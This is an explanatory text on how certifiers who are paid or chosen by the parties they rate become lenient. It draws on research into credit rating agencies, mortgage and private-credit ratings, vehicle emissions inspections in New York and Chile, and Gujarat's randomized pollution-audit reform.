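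Free riding is also a long-standing problem for investor-paid ratings. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which these ratings are more accurate but cannot displace issuer-paid ones, partly because other investors benefit from them without paying. If Xia is right that Egan-Jones improves S&P's ratings, everyone who relies on S&P benefits from a check that Egan-Jones's subscribers pay for.

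## Credit ratings of mortgage securities and private loans

An issuer of mortgage securities can hide a bad rating much more easily than a company that sells ordinary bonds. The issuer learns each agency's likely rating before hiring any of them, pays only the agencies it prefers, and can keep redesigning the security until it gets the rating it wants. Before 2008 the agencies gave AAA ratings to trillions of dollars of these securities, and from 2007 onwards they downgraded many of them.

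### How a pool of mortgages becomes AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a bond whose payments come from a pool of mortgages. An investment bank puts the loans into a trust, and the trust sells several bonds, called tranches, with different claims on the payments. Repayments go to the most senior tranche first. Losses fall on the most junior tranche until it is wiped out, then on the next one up. The share of the pool that ranks below a tranche is its cushion, or subordination.

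*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) describes a deal that J.P. Morgan closed in May 2008. The deal pooled 79 commercial mortgages on which borrowers owed $1,166 million. Moody's and Fitch gave their top grade to nine of the 26 tranches, worth $994 million. The most junior of the nine had a cushion of 14.75 percent, so it would lose nothing until the pool had lost $172 million. If the agencies had required a cushion of 20 percent, only $933 million could have received the top grade. The bank would have had to sell the other $61 million at the higher yields that riskier bonds pay.

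The issuer thus starts from the grade it wants and asks how small a cushion an agency will accept for it. Several months before the sale, it tells the agencies about the deal. Each does a preliminary analysis and privately tells the issuer what cushion it would require for each grade. The issuer then decides which agencies to hire, sometimes for only some of the tranches. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* models this as an auction in which the agencies' bids are cushions. The issuer pays some of the bidders to publish their ratings and builds the deal to the largest cushion that any of them requires. Brooks (2014), in *Morningstar*, reported that issuers of commercial mortgage bonds invited up to six agencies to a preliminary review.

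An agency typically earned its fee only if the issuer published its rating. In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so issuer payment alone cannot explain why ratings became inflated only decades later. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that ratings became inflated because the securities had become more complex. In their model, as in the earlier example of three certifiers, every agency is honest, but the issuer chooses which ratings to publish. Agencies mostly agree about a simple security, so an issuer gains little by asking several. They disagree more about a complex one, so the highest rating is much better than the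 average.

Suppose the right cushion for an AAA grade is 20 percent. Each agency is equally likely to ask for 18, 20 or 22 percent for a simple pool, and 10, 20 or 30 percent for a complex one. The issuer publishes only the rating that requires the smallest cushion.

| Agencies asked | Average cushion, simple pool | Average cushion, complex pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 13.3% |
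| 6 | 18.2% | 10.9% |

With three agencies and a complex pool, the chance that at least one of them asks for only 10 percent is 19 in 27, or about 70 percent. The issuer can therefore sell an average of $867 million of AAA bonds on a $1 billion pool instead of $800 million, although no agency has lowered its standards.

Investors who knew the issuer had asked three agencies could allow for this by requiring 6.7 points more cushion. The distortion therefore depends on investors who do not know about the shopping or do not think about it.

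### How a second agency can make ratings worse

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a model they published in final form in 2012, let the agencies lie as well. Half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half sometimes do. Some investors are trusting and take every rating at face value, while the rest understand the agencies' incentives. An agency that has found an investment to be bad still publishes a good rating if

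fee > e × q × R

The right side is the expected loss from the earlier model of honesty, with the chance of exposure now the product of e, the chance that the agency's analysis is right, and q, the chance that a bad investment defaults. R is the future profit at stake. With a fee of 3, e of 0.8, q of 0.5 and R of 10, the expected loss is 4, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. If a boom lowers q to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 2.4, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates the rating. Booms also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee an issuer will pay for a good rating.

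A second rating agency can do harm even when both agencies are honest. Suppose 50 of 100 investments are bad, and each agency is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. With one agency, 40 good investments and 10 bad ones get a good rating, so 20 percent of the well-rated investments are bad. With two agencies, the issuer needs only one good rating and can leave the other unpublished. Then 48 good investments and 18 bad ones get at least one good rating, and 27 percent of these are bad.

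Of the 32 investments with exactly one good report, half are good and half are bad, which is no better than if nobody had rated them. Trusting investors still put more money into them. Investors who understand ratings shopping notice that the second rating is missing. They are better off with two agencies than with one, because only 2 of the 34 investments with two good reports are bad. Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency serves the market better than two under a broad range of conditions, and under all conditions when their model determines the value of reputation instead of assuming it.

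One advantage of competition in this model is that each of two agencies can charge less for a false good rating than a monopolist could, because a second good rating adds less to the security's price than the first. But each agency also has less future profit to lose if it is caught lying. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme.

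### Shopping and catering before the 2008 crisis

The two models lead to different remedies, so it matters which describes the market better. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested both in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, using data on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO repackages a pool of debts, often tranches of earlier mortgage securities, into new tranches. The sample covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion.

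If agencies are honest and issuers shop for ratings, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than one with a single AAA rating, because the single rating suggests that another agency refused to give AAA. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded a yield 4 to 5 basis points higher on CDOs rated by only Moody's or only S&P. On an average deal, an extra 4 basis points cost the issuer about $1.5 million, while a second rating cost about $500,000.

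The investors were wrong, because CDOs with ratings from both agencies did worse. The odds that a CDO with only one of the two ratings would suffer an "event of default", a breach of conditions fixed in its prospectus, were about a quarter to a third of the odds for one with both. Unlike a count of downgrades, this measure does not depend on the agencies' later opinions. But only 11 percent of the deals had a single rating, and those deals may have differed in ways that Griffin and colleagues could not measure. An earlier study by Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside CDOs and found that those with a single rating did worse, but its data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

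Griffin and colleagues also obtained the assumptions each agency had used in its model for 716 CDOs. The agencies gave the same AAA grades to nearly all the tranches they both rated, but their estimates of the chance that the underlying debts would default differed by 30 percent on average. Their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57 percent. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth.

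The agencies reached the same grades by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its AAA figure about 7 percent above its model's result. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 percent. The adjusted deals later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the agencies did not have good reasons for the adjustments, such as information their models left out. S&P also made more severe downgrades than Moody's to the deals it had originally thought riskier.

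This is strong evidence of catering, though it does not show how much catering contributed to the crisis. Agencies did not discuss ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what another had offered. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

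Shrinking cushions caused similar trouble in commercial mortgages. In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, Stanton and Wallace studied deals from 1996 to 2008. They found that the loans had hardly changed and that defaults were in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s. They blame the market's collapse mainly on rating agencies that had let cushions shrink until supposedly safe tranches had too little protection.

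*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, published by Stories.Finance, attributes S&P's errors to its analysts' lack of skill. Almost nobody issued new subprime securities between 2007 and 2009, so S&P had no fees from new deals to win, yet its ratings of existing securities stayed too high. Incompetence may well explain part of the inflation, and an agency may also be slow to downgrade because that means admitting a mistake. But neither explains why, before the crisis, S&P made larger adjustments where Moody's model was more generous.

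### New agencies after the crisis

After the crisis more agencies competed for this business, among them DBRS and the start-up Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that the entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies. The gap was widest for interest-only tranches, which receive only the interest left over after the other tranches are paid. The established agencies' ratings also became more generous as entrants gained market share in a type of product, though Flynn and Ghent call the evidence for this suggestive. The entrants arrived when the established agencies' reputations were very poor, which should have been a good time to win business by being strict.

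Rating agencies could lose business by being strict. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) describes how DBRS and Kroll won business around 2013 and 2014 while investors complained that the two agencies were too generous. Moody's had asked banks for larger loss cushions under the riskiest commercial mortgage bonds, and the banks hired other agencies. S&P rated three-quarters of the deals backed by a single borrower's property in 2014, according to Financial Advisor (2014). Nomura analysts warned that fewer such deals might be possible without S&P, because Moody's and Fitch required larger cushions.

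S&P had itself been shut out of rating fusion deals not long before. These deals, which mix a few large commercial mortgages with many small ones, made up about a third of the market. In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments, and the new method tended to allow smaller cushions against losses. The SEC later alleged that S&P's reports to investors still showed figures from the old method. In July 2011, after investors asked questions, S&P announced a review and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was almost complete. The deal collapsed, and nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal for more than a year.

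In September 2012 S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion over cushions. Within weeks J.P. Morgan hired it, along with three other agencies. Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same tranches, using

effect = (S&P's rating − rivals' rating after July 2011) − (the same difference before)

The comparison is between ratings of the same tranche, so the quality of the loans cannot explain the result. Before July 2011 the three agencies had never disagreed on a fusion tranche. Afterwards S&P's ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher, and a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher when Baghai and Becker excluded tranches that every agency rated AAA. The gap appeared only in fusion deals that were large or came from issuers with a large market share. S&P won back only part of its lost business.

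The effect is small, and lenient judgment is not the only possible cause. After the shutout, an issuer would have had little reason to hire S&P unless S&P's cushion was smaller than its rivals'. Shopping among agencies that honestly disagreed would then make S&P's published ratings look generous even if its average standard had not changed. The method may also miss some leniency, since it covers only tranches that S&P and a rival both rated and so leaves out cases where the issuer dropped the stricter agency entirely. This could be why Baghai and Becker saw no S&P leniency outside fusion deals while Nomura's analysts did.

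The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), concludes that S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies. In 2015 S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges and accepted a one-year ban on rating fusion deals. The ban punished S&P for misleading investors, but issuers had already punished it for more than a year for withdrawing ratings it could no longer defend. A certifier that expects to be punished for correcting its mistakes has a reason to keep quiet about them.

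### Disclosure and up-front fees

In the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, the US Congress found that Moody's and S&P served most of the market and that "additional competition is in the public interest", as Bizzotto notes. After the financial crisis, reformers focused instead on how issuers chose and paid the agencies.

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay up front for a preliminary rating, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model this removes the reason to inflate ratings, because an agency no longer earns more by giving a good one. Issuers could still publish only their best rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require them to disclose every rating they obtained. The model is less reassuring when agencies depend on repeat business. In the years before the crisis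 12 banks arranged 80 percent of subprime mortgage deals, and an agency paid up front still had reason to worry about whether a bank would hire it again.

Since 2010, an SEC rule has required issuers of structured securities to give other rating agencies the same information they give the agencies they hire. Rivals could then publish unsolicited ratings and expose an inflated one, the role Egan-Jones played for corporate bonds in Xia's study. Few such ratings followed. Analyzing a deal takes several weeks, nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, and an agency that publishes one risks annoying banks that might become clients.

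Griffin and colleagues read the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as calling for public disclosure of the ratings that issuers solicit. Before the Act, an issuer could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep an unwelcome rating secret. A disclosure rule covers formal requests, but a banker can still ask an agency informally how large a cushion against losses it would want. Four years after the Act, issuers of commercial mortgage bonds were still inviting up to six agencies to preliminary reviews.

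### The plan to assign agencies to issuers

In May 2010 the Senate approved a more radical proposal, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have taken the choice of rating agency away from issuers. A board overseen by the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and to set up such a system if it judged that doing so was in the public interest. The SEC's staff published its study in December 2012, and the SEC did not adopt the plan.

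Assigning rating agencies at random addresses both ratings shopping and catering. In the example of the complex pool, a randomly chosen agency would require a cushion of 20 percent on average, while the most lenient of the three would require 13.3 percent. Under assignment, Moody's could also have required larger cushions in 2013 without losing the business.

Critics worry that an agency with guaranteed work, no longer afraid of losing clients, would have less reason to invest in good models. Bolton and colleagues see the same weakness in up-front fees. The overseer could give more deals to the agencies with the best records, but AAA bonds rarely default, so records are slow to build. If one in 1,000 properly rated AAA tranches failed, and a lax agency's tranches failed five times as often, the lax agency would have more than a one-in-three chance of no failures after 200 ratings. Mortgage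 defaults also cluster, so the overseer might learn which agency was careless only after the next crash.

An overseer could examine the agencies' working assumptions before any default occurs. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their key assumptions, their data, their fees and any adjustments beyond their models. Comparing these disclosures for the same deal would show which agency had departed from its own method. Assigning agencies to deals would make the comparisons more useful, since the agency would not have been picked for its leniency.

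Assignment would also stop strong issuers from choosing a strict agency to set themselves apart, as strong insurers did when they went to S&P. The Senate's plan limited this loss by allowing issuers to buy further ratings, but that would bring back ratings shopping wherever regulators or investors accepted the better of two grades. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* points out that agencies also sell other services to the companies they rate, so a client could still reward a lenient agency under assignment.

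None of these objections shows that random assignment would be worse than letting issuers choose. Most are reasons to add other measures, such as re-checks and a limit on side business. Random assignment cannot by itself make an agency competent, and nobody has tried it for credit ratings. The best evidence on it comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Private ratings of insurers' loans

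Ratings shopping is harder to detect if the public never sees the rating. Life insurers have been buying more private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other nonbank lenders. Many of these loans carry a private letter rating, which only the issuer and a limited group of investors can see. The rating still helps determine the insurer's capital requirement. Since 2021 the US capital charge has changed with almost every notch, so a small upgrade can save an insurer money.

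The insurer has reason to welcome an inflated rating, as with the high-yield bonds that Egan-Jones upgraded. The policyholders, who would suffer if the insurer failed, cannot see the rating. The insurer may know that the rating is generous, unlike the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, who are deceived.

American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 percent of their bonds, according to Private Equity Wire. Smaller agencies accounted for most of the growth in private ratings. Specialized agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from about 2,000 in 2019, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by the magazine Institutional Investor. Moody's, S&P and Fitch together rated about 1,000 in each of those two years.

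In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller rating agencies may face commercial pressure to give better grades. *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025), a Financial Times report, quotes its concern that this could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness". Soon afterwards Colm Kelleher, the chair of the bank UBS, complained of a "massive growth in small rating agencies ticking the box for compliance". Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) also reports insurers' reply that they decide for themselves whether a rating is valid and that many make their own risk assessments. This may protect an insurer from overpaying for a loan, but it doesn't change the capital requirement, which follows the published scale whatever the insurer believes.

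The most direct comparison came from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate. Its Securities Valuation Office makes its own assessments of some securities that insurers hold. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that private ratings from small agencies averaged 3.01 notches above the office's assessments, and those from large agencies 1.9 notches above. Three notches separate BB from BBB. In 17 cases the private rating moved a security from junk to investment grade.

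The gap is 1.9 notches even for the large agencies, which suggests that much of it is unrelated to an agency's size. The valuation office may be strict, or private ratings may be lenient regardless of which agency gives them. Insurers may also seek a private rating mainly when they expect it to be higher than the office's assessment, which would make the gap in these cases larger than in private ratings generally.

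The comparison is also disputed. Fitch used the NAIC's figures in a December 2024 report that criticized smaller agencies, and republished that report in May 2025. KBRA replied that the NAIC had retracted the report containing the figures months before Fitch first used them, and that Fitch was trying to enter the private credit market itself. Both agencies have an interest in the outcome. In May 2026 the German agency Scope Ratings (2026) sent the EU's markets regulator a collection of Financial Times articles about the dispute, in response to its call for evidence.

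In June 2026 Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School compared privately and publicly rated bonds in life insurers' portfolios. *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026), the school's summary, states that the private ratings were more inflated and less accurate. Bonds with private ratings were later impaired more often than comparable ones with public ratings, yet insurers had to hold less capital against them. Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* estimates that insurers would need $4.5 billion more capital without this gap. That is just under 1 percent of the $481 billion they hold in such bonds, so the average insurer is in little danger. But the article reports that private ratings cover up to 36 percent of the portfolio at some firms, where the shortfall could matter much more.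 It adds that the U.S. Treasury and the SEC are increasing their scrutiny of these ratings.

KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026), published within days of the study, accepts that the growth of private ratings raises a policy question but disputes that the evidence shows widespread ratings inflation. KBRA saw at most "pockets of regulatory sensitivity". Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle because private ratings are confidential and rarely traded loans have no market price to compare with their grades. Default records will take years to build up, as they did for mortgage securities.

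In August 2024 the NAIC therefore gave its valuation office the power to challenge a rating that it does not consider a reasonable measure of risk. The power was due to take effect in January 2026. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports that it did, while KBRA wrote that the start had been delayed. An insurer that expects the office to overrule a generous rating has less reason to buy one. But the office must choose which of several thousand private ratings to examine, and insurers will learn from its choices which kinds it tends to leave alone.

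## Vehicle emissions tests in New York and pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers may need years of default data to tell that a credit rating was too generous. Car exhaust and factory wastewater, by contrast, have legal limits and can be measured with instruments, so researchers can compare a certifier's report with an independent test. Two studies published in 2013 measured leniency this way, one using 28 million car inspections in New York State and the other a randomized experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India.

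### How garages earn from inspections

The US Environmental Protection Agency requires many states to test cars' emissions, and most of these states license private garages to do it. The driver chooses and pays the garage, but the state and everyone who breathes the air rely on the result.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) describes how little a New York garage earns from the emissions test itself. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. But the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee spends more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Garages typically keep about half of that as gross margin, so keeping the customer is worth some $1,100 a year, about 40 times the higher test fee. Passing an old, polluting car also keeps it on the road, where it will need more repairs than a new one.

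A garage can get immediate repair work by failing a car, but this incentive is weaker than the incentive to pass it, because the driver can have the car retested at another garage, and a driver who has spent $450 on repairs gets a one-year exemption even if the car still fails. Since prices are fixed, garages have to compete in other ways, and most drivers care mainly about passing.

Leniency seems to come more from garage policy than from private deals with inspectors. Inspectors earn hourly wages, undercover investigations have seldom found bribes, and inspectors who change jobs tend to adopt their new employer's pass rate.

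*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that California garages catered to drivers because drivers could give inspectors a reason to help cars pass. State officials also tested about 2,500 cars a year at the roadside. Private garages failed about 20 percent of cars, while officials would have failed about 40 percent of similar ones. But newer cars tested by dealers were no less likely to fail than in the officials' tests. The manufacturer's warranty covered emissions repairs on these cars, so their drivers had no repair bill to avoid.

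Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, followed drivers who had their cars tested in 1990 and again in 1992 at a group of 29 garages in Fresno. Of the drivers who passed the first time, 72 percent returned to the same garage, compared with 56 percent of those who failed. After Hubbard adjusted for price and other differences between garages, drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them. Failing one more car a month would eventually cost the average garage $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

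An earlier Hubbard paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimated that an independent garage would lose 5.6 inspections a month by failing one more car a month. The failed drivers themselves could account for only a small part of that loss, so other drivers must have heard about the garage's strictness. Regulators had kept garages' failure rates unpublished, so drivers did not learn this from official figures.

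Hubbard also found that chain stores such as Sears failed more cars than independent garages, and that failure rates rose with the number of inspectors a firm employed. An inspector with many colleagues gains little from any one driver's repeat business.

### Measuring leniency in New York

Bennett and colleagues studied tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages. All the cars were built in 1996 or later, and inspectors tested them by connecting a reader to the car's diagnostic computer. A car fails if the computer has recorded a malfunction and turned on the check-engine light. It also fails if too many of its "readiness indicators" are unset, which means the car has not run long enough since someone last cleared the computer's memory. A mechanic can therefore cheat by clearing the memory shortly before the test, as long as enough indicators are set again by then. An inspector can also cheat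 by plugging the reader into a healthy car of the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta passed 1,400 defective cars this way in five months.

Nobody observed cheating in the New York data. Bennett and colleagues inferred it from pass rates, on the reasoning that an individual car may be unusually clean for its age, but a garage's whole clientele is unlikely to be. In simplified form, they estimated

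chance of passing = b × (number of other garages within 0.2 miles) + effects of mileage, model year, make and model, area and year + error

Garages had an average of 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and nearly half had none. A positive b means similar cars passed more often where more garages were competing.

With all the controls, one more nearby rival raised a garage's pass rate by an estimated 0.089 percentage points. On average 93 percent of cars passed, so about 700 of every 10,000 would fail, and with one more nearby rival about nine of those would pass. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

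They calculate that these extra passes added as much pollution as a million more cars would, assuming that every wrongly passed car polluted 20 times as much as the average car. That estimate is probably too high, because only the worst 1 percent of cars pollute that much, while about 7 percent of New York's tests ended in failure.

In New York, failing a test also made a driver 11 percent less likely to return to the garage the following year, and drivers were more likely to switch where there were more garages nearby. Competition seems to have reduced the number of strict garages more than it increased the number of very lenient ones. Of the garages that never had a nearby rival, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. The difference in the share of very lenient garages was smaller and could be due to chance.

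In 2010, New York State conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits to catch cheating garages, revoked the licenses of 66 and suspended 109 others.

### Other explanations for the higher pass rates

Garages that are close together might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, such as mechanics learning from one another. Bennett and colleagues checked for this by looking at 442 garages that test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a city government or an electric utility. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

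Garages without rivals might also pass fewer cars because they are too busy to help cars pass, even by honest means. A rule on readiness indicators can be used to test this explanation. Cars up to model year 2000 can pass with two unset indicators, but newer cars can have only one. Cheating by clearing the memory is therefore much easier with a 2000 model than with a 2001 model, although the two cars are almost the same age. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older group by 0.254 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer group. Busy mechanics or differences between neighborhoods would have affected both groups, so this is the best evidence in the study that garages were cheating to keep customers.

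The effect also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to change garages. The main effect held whether Bennett and colleagues measured competition by driving time or by distance, using distances from 0.1 to 1 mile. Garages on either side of the border between the $27 and $11 price zones responded to competition in much the same way.

The evidence on new garages is weaker. In the first year after opening, a garage's pass rate rose more steeply with the number of nearby rivals than an established garage's did, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than an established garage's. On the published estimates, the steeper rise makes up this difference only when there are five rivals, and most garages had far fewer, so new garages usually passed a smaller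 share of cars. Some of their customers may have come because their cars had already failed elsewhere.

Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove causation, because garages choose where to open. But an explanation based on location would have to account for the difference between 2000 and 2001 models.

### A larger effect when a monopoly ends

The effect in New York is small, perhaps because few of its garages were true monopolies. A garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within a mile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many inspection stations each town has. Chilean stations are not allowed to repair cars or sell anything else, so they gain from leniency only by attracting more inspections.

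In their model, two stations might both become lenient even though both would earn more if both stayed honest. Suppose two stations share 300 drivers who each pay $30. If one station is lenient and the other honest, 200 drivers go to the lenient one, and the other 100 choose the honest one for its shorter line. Leniency costs a station $6 per test on average because the station risks losing its license.

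| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| Station is lenient | $4,800 | $3,600 |

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does, so both are lenient and earn $3,600 each instead of the $4,500 they would earn if both were honest. If stricter enforcement raises the cost of leniency to $9 per test, two honest stations would stay honest, because one that turned lenient alone would earn only $4,200. But two lenient stations would also stay lenient, because they earn $3,150 each and one that became honest alone would earn $3,000. Only a cost above $10 makes honesty the better choice whatever the other station does. A single owner of both stations would be honest, because drivers would have nowhere else to go.

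Between 2015 and 2024, new competitors entered 13 Chilean vehicle inspection markets. Barahona and colleagues compared results for the same cars at the same stations before and after, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The pass rate for the whole inspection, which also covers safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, it rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, which roughly halved the rejection rate. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, when the existing one knew that a rival was coming. Most of the increase came from markets going from one firm to two, and further entrants made little difference.

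Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, and found almost no effect, although other research had found signs of cheating there. The method compares stations with more or fewer rivals very close by, so it can miss leniency common to the whole city.

The Chilean estimates have weaknesses too. They became smaller and less precise when Barahona and colleagues removed the separate time trend for each station. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in markets with a new competitor, but this estimate comes from only seven such markets and was no longer statistically significant after two years. Traffic accidents did not change. Inspections became 26 percent shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work.

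Stations were lenient even though government inspectors visited them about once a week without notice. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose giving each market to a single firm through a competitive tender, as some jurisdictions in Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. Firms would still compete for the license, but drivers could not then switch to a more lenient station. The alternative is to keep several stations, assign each driver to one, and let drivers trade assignments or pay a tax to switch.

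### The old audit system in Gujarat

Gujarat ran an experiment in which it assigned pollution auditors to factories. In 1996 the state's High Court had introduced yearly private audits for factories with a high potential for pollution. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under this system, the plant chose and paid its auditor.

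The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and it could close plants that submitted no audit and cut off their water and electricity.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant and analyzing its samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports. Industry went to court to have the audits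 abolished on the grounds that the regulator did not act on them, but lost.

### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways.

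1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. The plant no longer paid them.
3. Staff of independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that re-checks were possible but not when they would happen.
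4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The accuracy score for each pollutant was

(auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of re-check readings

A score of zero means the two readings match, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution. For example, many plants had a limit of 30 milligrams per liter for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. Re-checks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 30 at a plant whose true level was 191 would score (30 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8. The formula then averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants and weighted the two groups equally.

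### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants still audited under the old system. The auditors of those plants didn't know that this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
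| Readings in the same range in re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between audits and re-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent.

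Many of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit. Auditors who invented numbers had a reason to choose that band, because it showed compliance without attracting attention. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some might have run their filters that day and shut them off before the re-check, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. But that doesn't explain the narrow band, since those plants' readings would still have been scattered below the limit.

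In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the results came from better auditors volunteering for the new system. They compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm reported more violations in plants under the new system. The difference was less certain when they also used re-checks to account for the plants' true pollution, because they had far fewer re-check readings.

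About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, which cut very high levels but stayed over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was over the limit but less than 1.5 times it.

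Extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system account for part of the estimated reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the readings were genuine because the same plants had exceeded limits before. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

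The last measurements date from July 2011, so the experiment cannot show how the system would work over many years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the system's effects might weaken if, for example, the colleges began to collude with the auditors. But a permanent system could also deter cheating better, because auditors with steady work would have more to lose.

### What each change contributed

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, and the experiment had too few plants to test random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks separately. The results therefore support assigning auditors and re-checking their work together, but don't show how much any one measure would have achieved alone.

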